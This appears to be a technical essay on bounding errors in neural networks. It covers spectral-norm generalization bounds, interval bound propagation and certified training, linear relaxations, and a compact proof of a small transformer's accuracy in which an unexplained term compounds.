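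The best measures in the same study also describe the effect of changing the weights, but they are based on direct measurements of that effect. One is found by searching for the most damaging change to the trained weights and recording how large a change the network tolerates before its training error exceeds 10%. A version that scales each change to the size of the weight scored 0.484. In this test, measuring the effect of weight changes therefore worked much better than predicting it from a product of norms.

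Even the better measures are unreliable. Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, argued that averages hide failures, so they looked at how each of 24 measures performed on the changes it handled worst. Every measure got the direction wrong every time for at least one kind of change. *Investigating Generalization by Controlling Normalized Margin* (2022) reports that margins divided by the spectral bound can be made to correlate with test error in one experiment and anti-correlate in another, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they control generalization. The benchmark *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift* (2026) still includes the product of spectral norms.

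Spectral-norm bounds can grow as training data is added, when they should shrink. In *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, Nagarajan and Kolter (2019) trained five-layer networks of width 1,024 on handwritten digits until 99% of the examples had a margin of at least 10. As the number of examples $m$ grew, test error fell like $m^{-0.43}$, while the product of spectral norms grew in proportion to $m$ and both spectral bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. At these rates, ten times as much data would cut the test error by almost two thirds and increase the bounds almost fivefold or more.

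These networks were trained with a batch size of one, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches. Dziugaite and colleagues found that most of their measures predicted the effect of more training data well, so the bounds' growth depends on the training procedure.

### Measuring tolerance to noise

Dziugaite and Roy obtained useful bounds by another method. They started from a trained network and adjusted the weights and the amount of noise on each one to minimize the PAC-Bayes bound. They also centered the fixed distribution on the network's random starting weights, so that the KL term depended on how far training had moved the weights rather than on their size.

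On the two-class digit task, the complexity term ranged from about 5,100 to 8,600 across six networks, which gave bounds of 16–22% on the error rate. These bounds apply to networks that redraw their weights at random for every prediction, whose test error was about 3%, and not to the original network with its fixed weights. The worked example uses a different task and architecture, but its complexity term of $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ gives an idea of how loose the norm-based calculation can be.

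In *Stronger generalization bounds for deep nets via a compression approach*, Arora, Ge and colleagues (2018) studied what makes a trained network tolerate noise. They added Gaussian noise to the input of one layer at a time in VGG-19, a 19-layer image classifier. The noise vector was 10% as long as the layer's normal input, and it shrank rapidly relative to the activations as it passed through the later layers.

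A single matrix can have this effect. The earlier 1,000-by-1,000 matrix, with one singular value of 10 and the rest equal to 1, makes an activation along its most-stretched direction ten times longer but random noise only about 5% longer. Noise that starts at 10% of the activation's length therefore ends at about 1%. The large singular value that reduces the relative noise also makes the product bound ten times larger.

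Arora and colleagues turn this into a quantity they call the layer cushion, the largest $\mu_i$ for which

$$\|W_i a\|_2 \ge \mu_i\,\|W_i\|_F\,\|a\|_2$$

for every activation $a$ that a training example produces at the input of layer $i$. In the example, the cushion is 0.30 if the activations all lie along the most-stretched direction and about 0.03 if they point in typical random directions. A larger cushion means that the layer favors real activations over noise.

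They define a second cushion for stretches of several layers, which replaces $W_i$ with the Jacobian between two layers. In a ReLU network, this Jacobian is the product of the weight matrices with the inactive neurons removed, so the proof can use the norm of the actual product at each training example. In the earlier 20-layer network whose layers undo each other, for example, the Jacobian at an input with positive entries is the identity.

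The proof then compresses each weight matrix by recording its correlations with a set of random matrices fixed before the data is seen. The compression errors behave much like Gaussian noise, so the cushions limit their effect on the output. With better cushions, the compressed network needs fewer numbers, and the bound depends on how many it needs rather than on a product of spectral norms.

This assumes that the network behaves almost linearly under the compression noise and that the activation functions do not shrink the activations too much. The team measures these properties and the cushions only on training examples. The final bound applies to the compressed network. Extending it to the original would require showing that the same properties hold on every possible input, which the team leaves to future work.

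The bound was many orders of magnitude smaller than the spectral bounds, the best of which was around $10^{15}$ for VGG-19 with constants, logarithms and some depth factors left out. It reduced one of the later layers from 2.36 million weights to about 23,000 effective weights, but gave an earlier layer 3.5 million, almost six times its actual number. The seven layers with reported figures have about 4.2 million effective weights in total, against 50,000 training images, so this bound is still vacuous.

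### Removing part of the product

To bound the activations entering each layer, Nong and Ledent use the largest activation that any training example produces there, instead of the product of the earlier layers' spectral norms. The later layers' spectral norms remain in the bound, so it can still grow exponentially with depth. If most weights are exactly zero, another version of their bound counts the nonzero weights and contains no product.

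Bapu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Architecture Independent Generalization Bounds for Overparametrized Deep ReLU Networks*, make the product of spectral norms equal to 1 by choosing the weights directly. In their construction, the first layer does all the computation and the later layers pass its output along. The construction works only if the number of training examples is at most the input dimension, which is 784 for MNIST images. Their bound also depends on the labels of the test examples, and anyone who has those labels can measure the test error without the bound.

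### Counting bits

The bounds that now work for language models don't require tracking errors through the layers. Researchers compress the network, measure the compressed version's performance on the training data, and count the bits needed to describe that version. The measured performance already reflects any damage from compression, so they don't have to bound the damage separately.

Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, apply this to language models that learn by attempting tasks whose answers a program can check. If $C$ is the number of bits needed to describe the change from the original model, and the team samples many answers to each of $m$ training prompts, their guarantee is approximately

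$$\text{accuracy on new prompts} \ge \text{measured accuracy} - \sqrt{\frac{C\ln 2 + 2\ln C + \ln(2/\delta)}{2m}} .$$

With 10,000 prompts and a 100-bit change, the guarantee is about 6 percentage points below the measured accuracy. If the change instead consisted of ten million trained 16-bit numbers, the guarantee would be about 7,400 points below, so the method depends on extreme compression.

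To achieve this, the team first trains a large update to the model in the usual way. They then train a student model with very few parameters to imitate the result, and round those parameters. The bound's penalty depends only on the length of the final description, so the first update can be any size. The compressed models kept 84–97% of the accuracy of models with standard updates. On mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was within 6–11% of the measured accuracy.

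The guarantee assumes that new prompts come from the same distribution as the training prompts, and that the original model was fixed independently of the training prompts. The guarantee would not hold if those prompts had leaked into the model's earlier training. Zhu and colleagues credit Lotfi and colleagues with non-vacuous compression bounds for pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict ordinary text.

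Other recent bounds also describe something smaller than the full set of weights. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) gives non-vacuous bounds for choosing a prompt for a fixed model. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the active features in a learned dictionary. Its bound for GPT-2 Small is 14.84 bits per token, compared with 15.62 for random guessing and a measured loss of 7.37. With 32,000 calibration samples instead of 200,000, the bound rises to 20.11 and is vacuous. *Bound to Disagree* (2026) derives bounds from certifiable substitutes for a network, and cites a 2025 paper by Than and Phan on non-vacuous bounds for unmodified trained networks.

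### What carries over to an unexplained term

A vacuous generalization bound is weak evidence that a bound on an unexplained term will also be vacuous. If an explanation of the five-layer example misses 1% of each weight matrix, measured by spectral norm, the perturbation lemma limits the change in the output to about 43. The change must stay below about 7 to preserve every classification with a margin of 10. The bound is too large by a factor of 6, whereas the generalization bound for the same network exceeded 100% by a factor of 273,000. If the explanation missed less than 0.16% of each matrix, the lemma would guarantee that these classifications are preserved.

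With 24 such layers, the explanation would be allowed to miss less than one billionth of each matrix. The product of spectral norms affects both kinds of bound in the same way, and in deep networks it is enough to make either one too loose to be useful.

Generalization bounds can also fail for reasons unrelated to how errors spread through layers. Nagarajan and Kolter prove that in some settings, a guarantee is almost vacuous if it covers all the networks training might produce and limits the gap between training and test error in both directions. This holds even if the guarantee covers only networks with very low test error. One of their examples is a linear classifier, which has a single layer and no product of norms, so a better bound on how errors spread would not help. A bound on an unexplained term does not have this problem because it concerns one network that is already fixed.

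The success of compression doesn't transfer directly to explanations either. An explanation is also a simplified network, and researchers can measure its error rate on held-out data without any of these bounds, but the resulting guarantee covers only the explanation, not the real network. The real network's error rate is at most the explanation's error rate plus the rate at which the two disagree. If they agree on 10,000 fresh inputs chosen at random, then with 95% confidence they disagree on at most 0.03% of all inputs. That still allows 300 disagreements per million inputs, which could include a rare but dangerous behavior.

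## Interval bound propagation and its growth with depth

The product bound describes each layer by a single number, its largest stretch, while interval bound propagation keeps a lower and an upper limit for every neuron. Researchers introduced it to neural networks in 2018 to prove that small changes to an image can't change its classification. It takes little compute, only about two passes through the network (Morawiecki, Śmieja and colleagues, 2019, *Fast and Stable Interval Bounds Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*).

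### The algorithm

Suppose the activations entering a layer have centre $\mu$, and entry $j$ can be off by at most $r_j$ in either direction. The layer's weights $W$ and biases $b$ move the centre to $W\mu + b$. A neuron's value changes most when every entry shifts in the direction that its weight favours, so the sizes of the shifts add up:

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r ,$$

where $|W|$ is $W$ with every entry replaced by its absolute value. A ReLU never reverses the order of two numbers, so it can act on the two ends separately, turning $[l, u]$ into $[\mathrm{ReLU}(l), \mathrm{ReLU}(u)]$. The next layer starts from the centres and half-widths of these new intervals.

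The matrix $A$ from the first section, with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), maps the input (1, −1) to itself. If each input entry can vary by up to 0.1 in either direction, the half-widths grow from 0.1 to 0.3, which gives the intervals [0.7, 1.3] and [−1.3, −0.7]. The ReLU turns the second interval into [0, 0]. That neuron is off for every allowed input, so its error becomes zero, an effect that a product of norms can't capture.

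Each interval is as narrow as possible, but together they form a box containing points that no allowed input reaches. For example, reaching the corner (1.3, −1.3) before the ReLU would require the input (1.3, −1.3), which is not allowed. If the next layer subtracted the second value from the first, the result could vary by only 0.2, but the intervals would allow 0.6.

### The wrapping effect

Rotations show how this slack builds up. Morawiecki and colleagues use a turn of 45 degrees:

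$$W = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad |W| = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

If each layer rotates its input by 45 degrees, the smallest axis-aligned box around a rotated square is $\sqrt2$ times as wide as the square. The next layer rotates this whole box, including its empty corners, so the box that encloses the result is wider by another factor of $\sqrt2$. After eight layers every point is back where it started, but the box is $(\sqrt2)^8 = 16$ times as wide as the original square.

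This is the wrapping effect, which Morawiecki and colleagues trace to Ramon Moore's 1979 work on interval methods. It is a familiar problem for programs that solve differential equations with guaranteed error limits. These programs follow a set of possible starting points through many short time steps, and the obvious method draws a new box after each step. Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024), in *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*, note that shorter steps make the overestimate worse. For example, if the full turn takes 360 steps of one degree, the box grows about 480-fold instead of 16-fold.

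Krukowski and colleagues work out the growth for random orthogonal matrices, the equivalent of rotations in $n$ dimensions. Each row of such a matrix has length 1, but its absolute values add up to about $\sqrt{2n/\pi}$. Every layer therefore multiplies the box by about

$$\sqrt{\frac{2n}{\pi}} ,$$

while the smallest box around the true set of outputs grows by this factor only once, however many layers there are. For $n = 100$ the factor is about 8. After five layers the propagated box is about 32,000 times as wide as the original, and the best possible box is 8 times as wide.

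Rotations preserve length, so the product of the spectral norms is 1 at every depth. Rotation also leaves a ball unchanged, but it can tilt a box relative to the axes, and interval bound propagation must then enclose the tilted box in a new axis-aligned one. In 100 dimensions, a box of half-width 1 has corners at a distance of 10 from its centre. If a rotation moves a corner onto an axis, the new box must extend 10 units along that axis, and its own corners are even further from the centre.

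The product bound is much better in this case. The original box fits in a ball of radius 10, and the ball passes through all five layers unchanged, so no output can be off by more than 10. This is close to the best possible limit of 8. Intervals do better in the earlier 20-layer network whose layers alternately double and halve each coordinate. The product bound there is about a million, while intervals give the exact answer because no layer mixes the coordinates.

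### When intervals are exact

Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, give an exact condition. For two linear layers, the best possible half-widths and the ones that intervals give are

$$|W_2W_1|\,r \qquad \text{and} \qquad |W_2|\,|W_1|\,r .$$

Each entry of $W_2W_1$ sums the contributions of all paths from one input to one output through the hidden neurons. Contributions with opposite signs cancel in the first formula but not in the second. For two successive 45-degree rotations, the two paths from the first input to the first output contribute ½ and −½, so the true effect is 0, but interval propagation gives 1. Intervals are exact for every box only if no two paths between the same input and output have contributions with opposite signs.

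Networks without negative weights satisfy this condition, and other networks can too, but it is still very restrictive. If no weight is zero and one input raises two outputs, then any other input that raises one of them must also raise the other. In a network with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the condition lets only 199 of the 10,000 signs in the combined matrix vary freely.

Mao and colleagues measure the precision of interval bounds by a network's tightness, which is the best possible half-width divided by the half-width from interval propagation. A tightness of 1 means the intervals are exact. For two linear layers with random Gaussian weights and 500 hidden neurons, the tightness is 0.056, so the intervals are about 18 times too wide. Tightness falls exponentially with depth, and at 20 layers of that width it is below $3 \times 10^{-13}$. Making all the weights smaller doesn't help, because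 both half-widths shrink by the same factor.

For ReLU networks, the team computes a local version of tightness around each input, leaving out inactive neurons. In experiments on random ReLU networks, they found the same exponential decline with depth.

### Training against the bounds

Training can make a network easier to bound. The training loss uses the lower limit on the correct class's score and the upper limits on the other classes' scores, instead of the actual scores. Minimising this loss pushes the network towards classifying every point in the box correctly.

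Early in training, the boxes are usually too wide for this to work. In one run by Morawiecki and colleagues, the provable error rate stayed at 100% for more than 100 passes through the data, although the ordinary error rate soon fell to about 20%. The usual remedy is to start with tiny boxes and enlarge them gradually. Morawiecki and colleagues also penalised wide intervals in the hidden layers, and the provable error rate then fell steadily.

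Mao and colleagues compared several ways of training a four-layer classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They allowed each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, to change by up to 2. Certified accuracy is the percentage of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that no allowed change alters the classification.

| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy | Tightness |
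|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging examples only | 81.2% | not reported | 0.001 |
| Intervals on small boxes around damaging examples | 75.6% | 57.7% | 0.182 |
| Intervals on the full box | 63.0% | 51.3% | 0.803 |

Full interval training made the bounds nearly exact but lowered ordinary accuracy by 18 percentage points. The sign condition suggests a reason, which is that a network can hardly have tight bounds without heavily restricting how it combines inputs. The small-box method achieved higher ordinary and certified accuracy with much looser intervals, so a network doesn't need nearly exact intervals to be certifiable.

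Depth makes the trade-off worse. When the team used full interval training on networks with 3 to 13 layers, the share of training images they could certify with intervals peaked at seven layers and then fell. Widening the networks kept raising this share, but by less and less.

Training with looser bounds has generally produced better networks than training with tighter ones. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to the relative smoothness of interval bounds, which makes them easier to optimise.

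### Current accuracies

The best recent methods combine intervals with adversarial training, which trains the network on the most damaging input changes an automated attack can find. De Palma also trains the network to imitate the internal activations of an adversarially trained one. In *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026) train it to imitate the other network's predictions instead. In *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) tuned the settings of existing methods more thoroughly.

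| Images | Largest change per colour value | Source | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Melis and colleagues | 79.2% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Kaulen and colleagues | 82.0% | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Melis and colleagues | 53.7% | 35.8% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 1/255 | Kaulen and colleagues | 39.8% | 30.7% |
| ImageNet at 64×64 pixels | 1/255 | De Palma | 28.6% | 14.1% |

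These networks have only seven layers. To produce the certificates, the verifiers used both intervals and the tighter methods described below, with time limits of 10 to 17 minutes per image.

Progress is slow. At 2/255, the best certified accuracy in the 2025 benchmark CTBench was 64.4%, less than a point below the figure from Melis and colleagues. At 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues got 35.4% from plain interval training, the 2018 method, just by tuning it well. An architecture with a Lipschitz constant of 1 did better at 8/255, reaching 40.4% in the comparison by Melis and colleagues. Kaulen and colleagues also warn that researchers commonly tune their settings on the test images, which inflates the results. They did this themselves in their main experiments to keep their results comparable.

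Verifiers can prove very little about networks trained without certified training. De Palma's network, adversarially trained for perturbations of up to 2/255, correctly classified 88.2% of unaltered test images and 73.3% under a strong set of attacks. The verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. The attacks may have missed some damaging changes, but much of the gap between 73.3% and 1.2% probably comes from the difficulty of proving robustness.

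### Keeping track of shared causes

Intervals are loose because they treat the neurons in a layer as independent, even when they depend on the same inputs. Krukowski and colleagues give the example of two quantities, $1 + x + 2y$ and $1 - x - 2y + z$, where $x$, $y$ and $z$ each lie between −1 and 1. The first lies in [−2, 4] and the second in [−3, 5], so adding the intervals gives [−5, 9]. But $x$ and $y$ cancel in the sum, leaving $2 + z$, which lies in [1, 3].

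Affine arithmetic avoids this by storing the formula itself for each neuron. Weight matrices only multiply and add, so in a linear network nothing is lost and the wrapping effect disappears. A ReLU that is certainly on or certainly off causes no loss either. If its input could have either sign, the method replaces the ReLU with a straight line and adds a new variable to cover the error. For an input between $-R$ and $R$, the rule that Krukowski and colleagues use gives

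$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = \tfrac14 x + \tfrac38 R + \tfrac38 R\,s, \qquad -1 \le s \le 1 .$$

The team tested this on image classifiers, using the spread of outputs from 1,000 random points in each input box as a lower limit on the true range. On their medium and large networks for handwritten digits, affine arithmetic gave ranges close to that limit. Interval bounds were much wider, and for larger boxes they often showed only that a class probability was between 0 and 1.

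The amount of computation depends on how many ReLUs are uncertain, because each one adds a variable that may have to be tracked for later neurons. The team also adapted a method from differential equations that stores accumulated errors in a rotated coordinate system. It was about as accurate, but its running time grows with the cube of the layer width, which made it too slow even on their small CIFAR-10 network.

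Linear relaxations such as CROWN and DeepPoly keep two formulas for each neuron, one that is never above its value and one that is never below it. Le, Duong and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding*, describe the procedure and use it on a network that reconstructs images sent by radio. If a ReLU's input $z$ lies between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

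$$\alpha z \;\le\; \mathrm{ReLU}(z) \;\le\; \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}$$

for any slope $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. To bound a neuron, the method starts from its formula and substitutes these lines backwards, layer by layer, until only the network's inputs remain. Shared causes can then cancel before it computes any limits. A version called α-CROWN also adjusts the slopes by gradient descent to tighten the result.

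This takes much more computation than interval propagation. Bounding each layer requires a separate pass back through all the earlier ones, so a 24-layer network requires 300 layer-by-layer substitutions instead of 24 forward steps. α-CROWN repeats all 300 substitutions every time it adjusts the slopes.

### Why the tighter methods still loosen with depth

The two lines and the ReLU's range enclose a triangle with area $\tfrac12 |l|\,u$. *IBP Regularization for Verified Adversarial Robustness via Branch-and-Bound* (De Palma, Bunel and colleagues, 2022) adds this area to the training loss to make networks easier to verify. Doubling both $l$ and $u$ makes the area four times as large. Loose limits in one layer therefore lead to larger triangles and more uncertain ReLUs in the next, which loosen the limits again.

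An artificial example shows that this can still produce exponential growth. Suppose every layer feeds its input to two identical ReLUs and computes

$$4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = 0 .$$

If $x$ lies between $-R$ and $R$, interval arithmetic gives an upper bound of $4R$ on the output. Affine arithmetic with the rule above cancels the $x/4$ terms, but it gives each ReLU its own error variable, so its bound is $3R$. A linear relaxation uses the upper line for one ReLU and the lower line for the other. Even with the best slope, ½, its bound is $2R$.

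| Method | Growth per layer | Growth over 20 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 4 | $1.1 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Affine arithmetic | 3 | $3.5 \times 10^{9}$ |
| Linear relaxation | 2 | $1.0 \times 10^{6}$ |

The true output is always zero. A program could spot the duplicate neurons and merge them, but not if their biases differed slightly.

Affine arithmetic is more elaborate than interval arithmetic, but it isn't always tighter. For example, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$ always equals $x$. Interval arithmetic gives its exact range, while affine arithmetic with the same rule gives a range that is 25% too wide.

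Branch and bound can remove the remaining slack by splitting each uncertain ReLU into two cases, on and off, and bounding them separately. De Palma and colleagues describe this method, which gives a definite answer if it has enough time. But each uncertain ReLU can double the number of cases, so the method works best when few ReLUs are uncertain.

Even with α-CROWN, Le and colleagues initially got only a vacuous limit on the average pixel error for the largest of their radio decoders. The limit was above 1 at every noise level they tried, and pixel values only run from 0 to 1. They then trained the decoder with a penalty on its product bound. This reduced the product bound from 215.6 to 25.5 and the limit on the pixel error to 0.08.

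### Intervals around an unexplained term

All of these methods can start from an error in the middle of a network, so they can also follow an unexplained term. Suppose an explanation leaves out a part $\Delta_k$ of each weight matrix $W_k$, and let $m_{k-1}$ list the largest possible size of each real activation entering layer $k$. Let $r_k$ now be a list with one error limit per neuron. Then

$$r_k \le |W_k - \Delta_k|\,r_{k-1} + |\Delta_k|\,m_{k-1} .$$

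This is the recursion from the section on multiplying layer constants, with matrices in place of norms. It also holds with ReLUs and has the same wrapping effect, but every layer adds a new box instead of only enlarging the first one.

The last term is often larger than necessary because it leaves out how the unexplained part depends on the activations. For example, suppose the unexplained part is the $\Delta$ of $A$ from the first section, with rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5), and the inputs are within 0.05 of (1, 0.9) in each entry. The formula $|\Delta|\,m$ allows an error of up to 1.0 in each output. But the first output's error is $0.5(x_1 - x_2)$, which lies between 0 and 0.1, and the second output's error is its negative. Since $\Delta$ is known, affine arithmetic or a linear relaxation could carry this formula forward, along with its connection to the explained part.

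In the radio decoder, an error in estimating the channel rotates all the received symbols by the same angle. Le and colleagues first gave each symbol its own interval, which ignores this shared cause, and then described the rotation with two numbers for the whole message. With the same training, the second method lowered the median error limit by up to 41%. For angle errors of up to 10 degrees, it raised the number of cases they could certify as safe from 19 to 192.

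An autoencoder's error also depends on the activation it reconstructs. In principle, a linear relaxation of the autoencoder could bound the error as a function of that activation. But the dictionary can contain many thousands of neurons, and each one whose state is uncertain would loosen the bound.

How the error is measured also affects the bounds. If the only limit on the error is that its length is at most $d$, a box around it needs half-width $d$ in every direction, and in 1,000 dimensions the corners of that box are about 32 times further out than the error can reach. Bounds are tighter if the length is used directly in the first linear layer, where a neuron can change by at most $d$ times the length of its row of weights. The formulas Le and colleagues give for linear relaxations allow this.

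Unexplained terms are probably much harder to bound than small changes to an image. A change of 2/255 is less than 1% of a colour value's range. Mao and colleagues report that typically only about 1% of neurons are uncertain in the certified-training literature. The autoencoder errors in the first section were 10–39% of the activations' typical distance from the mean. These figures aren't directly comparable, but errors that large could leave many more ReLUs uncertain.

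Certified training doesn't easily solve this problem, because it would change the network that researchers are trying to explain. They could instead train the explanation to be easy to bound, and use the version of the error recursion in which old errors pass through the explanation's layers. The fresh errors would then include every difference between the real layers and the explanation's layers. These errors may be large if the real layers rely on cancellations that an easily bounded explanation can't reproduce.

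## A proof about a small transformer in which unexplained terms compound

Gross and colleagues used an explanation of how a transformer works to prove a figure for its accuracy. They chose transformers small enough to test on every possible input, so each proved figure can be compared with the true one. They could also trace how a small unexplained term grew in the calculations until it was too large for the proof to be useful.

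### How the models find the largest number

Each model takes four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and outputs the largest, so there are $64^4$, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. It has one layer with a single attention head, vectors of 32 entries, and no feedforward block, normalization or biases. The team trained 151 models from different random starts, each on less than 2.5% of the possible inputs. On average, the models were correct on 99.92% of all inputs.

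Three sets of weights contribute to the output. The query–key circuit sets the attention scores. The output–value circuit determines what a number adds to the output scores when the head attends to it. The direct path carries the last number in the list to the output through the residual connection.

The team's explanation is that the head attends mostly to the largest number and copies it. They multiplied the query–key matrices to get a 64-by-64 table of attention scores, with a row for each possible last number and a column for each number the head could attend to. In the model they studied most closely, trained with random seed 123, the largest singular value of this table was about 7,440 and the next about 15. One simple pattern therefore makes up almost the whole table, with scores that barely depend on the row and rise steadily from left to right.

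Each increase of 1 in the number raises its attention score by about 1.22 after scaling for the softmax. The softmax exponentiates scores, so 50 gets 3.4 times as much weight as 49 and almost 450 times as much as 45. The copying works for numbers above about 6. The other parts hardly matter. When the team deleted the effect of a number's position on its attention score, average accuracy rose from 99.92% to 99.93%.

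### Turning the explanation into a proof

The simplest proof runs the model on every input. It takes about $2^{47}$ arithmetic operations, or 140 trillion, and requires no understanding of the model. A good explanation should allow a shorter proof, which the team calls a compact proof. They wrote programs that take the weights of any model with this architecture and return a number that provably never exceeds that model's accuracy. If the explanation is wrong for some model, the number is low but still valid as a lower bound.

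Attention takes a weighted average, which allows the first reduction in computation. To show that the model is right on a list, it is enough to check related lists with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. Checking these in their worst order takes about 34 million operations and proves an average accuracy of 95.3%. The team calls this the cubic proof because the work grows with the cube of the number of possible tokens. For models that find the largest of 20 numbers, the same method proved an accuracy of 88.4% in under two minutes, while trying every input would take about $2^{148}$ operations.

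Shorter proofs can't check every combination of three numbers, so they use pessimal ablation, which sets a part of the network to its most damaging possible value. For example, a shorter proof can combine each possible largest number with the last number whose direct path would do the most damage, even if that number isn't in the list. The proof counts every list covered by that case as correct if the model would still answer correctly, and as wrong otherwise.

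In the seed-123 model, when the head attends only to the largest number, that number's output score is usually at least 7 ahead of the rest. Attending only to another number can put a wrong answer ahead by about 43. If the proof allows for that worst case, it works only when the head puts at least 86% of its weight on the largest number. When the runner-up is one step below, the largest number gets at most 77%, so the proof cannot cover the list, although the model nearly always gets such lists right. When all three other numbers are three steps below, the largest gets 93%, which is enough for the proof to cover the list.

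Bounding two parts separately also loses any cancellation between them. To reduce this loss, the team moves the average of one part into the other before taking minimums. With this correction, the shorter proofs take about two million operations and reach 70.2% on average, compared with 34.9% without it.

### The error left in the attention scores

The table of attention scores is a product of four matrices,

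$$S = E_q\,Q\,K^\top \bar E^\top .$$

Here $E_q$ holds a vector for each possible number in the last position, $\bar E$ holds a vector for each number the head could attend to, and $Q$ and $K$ are the query and key weights. Multiplying these matrices is easy for 64 tokens, but the work grows with the square of the vocabulary size. To avoid that work, the team splits each matrix into one or two dominant patterns and a remainder.

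Expanding the product then gives 36 terms. Thirty-five of them contain at least one dominant pattern, which is a matrix built from just two vectors, so a program can compute them exactly with little work. The last term multiplies the four remainders:

$$R = E_q^{\perp}\,Q^{\perp}\,(K^{\perp})^\top(\bar E^{\perp})^\top .$$

$R$ is the unexplained term, and its four factors look like noise. Adding a constant to a whole row doesn't change the softmax, so the proof must bound the largest difference between two entries in the same row of $R$. In the seed-123 model, that difference is actually 1.85. Increasing the number by one adds about 6.9 to the attention score before scaling, so $R$ can shift the comparison between two numbers by the equivalent of about a quarter of a step.

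Finding that value exactly requires the multiplication that the proof is meant to avoid, so the proof uses a norm bound instead. The difference between entries $i$ and $j$ of a row comes from applying $R$ to a vector with a 1 in place $i$, a −1 in place $j$ and zeros elsewhere. That vector has length $\sqrt2$, so the difference is at most $\sqrt2\,\|R\|_2$. The spectral norm of $R$ is just under 7.6, which gives a bound of 10.7.

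Instead of multiplying the matrices, the program can multiply their norms. The four spectral norms are about 4, 1.4, 1.4 and 4, and their product of about 30 gives a limit of about 43. Frobenius norms take less computation because they need only one pass through the entries. They are a little over 10, 4, 4 and 10, and their product of 1,932 raises the limit to 2,732.

| How the limit on $R$ is found | Largest difference within a row | In steps of the number |
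|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 1.85 | 0.3 |
| Row differences | 5.67 | 0.8 |
| Spectral norm of $R$ | 10.7 | 1.6 |
| Product of four spectral norms | 43 | 6 |
| Row differences, recursive | 97 | 14 |
| Product of four Frobenius norms | 2,732 | 396 |

The numbers only go up to 63, so an error of 396 steps could reverse which of any two numbers the head attends to more, and a proof that allowed for that error would be vacuous.

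The Frobenius norm measures $R$ itself reasonably well. It is about 12, which would give a limit of 17. Almost all of the excess comes from the three multiplications, each of which makes the limit about 5.4 times looser. For random matrices of this width, the ratio of Frobenius norm to typical stretch is about the same, $\sqrt{32} \approx 5.7$. In a wider model, each multiplication would loosen the limit more.

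### Bounding row differences directly

The row-difference method does much better, because it bounds only the quantity that the proof needs. For a product $AB$, the difference between two entries of row $r$ satisfies

$$(AB)_{ri} - (AB)_{rj} = \sum_k A_{rk}\,(B_{ki} - B_{kj}) \;\le\; \sum_k |A_{rk}|\,\max_{i,j}(B_{ki} - B_{kj}) .$$

So a program can replace each row of $B$ with a single number, the gap between its largest and smallest entries. Take the row $(1, -1)$ and

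$$B = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The gaps in the rows of $B$ are 2 and 1, so the limit is 3. The actual product is $(1, 0)$, whose entries differ by 1, because the two contributions partly cancel. Taking absolute values discards that cancellation, as it does in interval bound propagation.

For $R$, the method gives a bound of 7.94, below the 10.7 from the spectral norm. The spectral norm gives a looser bound because it covers every combination of rows and columns, while only one row and two columns matter at a time here. When the team removed the two largest components from all four matrices before applying the method, the bound fell to 5.67.

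The method as described works on two matrices, so a program has to multiply some of the four together first. The recursive version avoids this by starting with the row gaps of the last matrix and multiplying them by the absolute values of each earlier matrix in turn. This takes work proportional to the number of weights, but each multiplication discards more cancellation, so the limit rises to 97. The four spectral norms give a lower limit of 43 but take more work to compute. The Frobenius limit takes about as much work as the recursive version but is 2,732.

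### The effect on the proved accuracy

These are the averages over all 151 models:

| Proof | Operations | Proved accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | $2^{47}$ | 99.9% |
| Cubic | $2^{25}$ | 95.3% |
| Shorter, attention scores multiplied out | $2^{21}$ | 70.2% |
| Shorter, row differences for $R$ | $2^{22}$ | 67.5% |
| Shorter, recursive row differences for $R$ | $2^{21}$ | 31.6% |

An uncertainty of less than one step lowers the proved accuracy by under three percentage points, but the recursive limit lowers it by more than half. The proof already required the largest number to exceed the others by up to about three steps. In a rough calculation, 14 more steps of uncertainty raise the required gap to about 17, and only 32% of all lists have a gap that large.

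When the team bounded the direct path's error with singular values alone, the proved accuracy fell even more sharply, to 0.0003%, or about 57 of the 16.8 million lists. These are probably lists of one number repeated four times, where attention can't cause an error.

At this size, the less computationally demanding treatments of $R$ save almost no work. They would save more with a large vocabulary, but every version still multiplies out the output–value circuit, because the team found no efficient way to bound it. The 31.6% proof therefore mainly demonstrates what happens when a proof combines errors without accounting for how they interact.

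The compounding also occurs within one attention head, across four matrices with no nonlinear step between them. Each multiplication made the spectral-norm bound about 1.6 times looser. At that rate, the bound for a chain of 48 matrices would be billions of times too large, but nobody has measured this for unexplained terms in a deep network. Error there would behave differently because it would pass through the large, explained parts of later layers as well as their remainders, each layer could add new error, and ReLUs could remove some of it.

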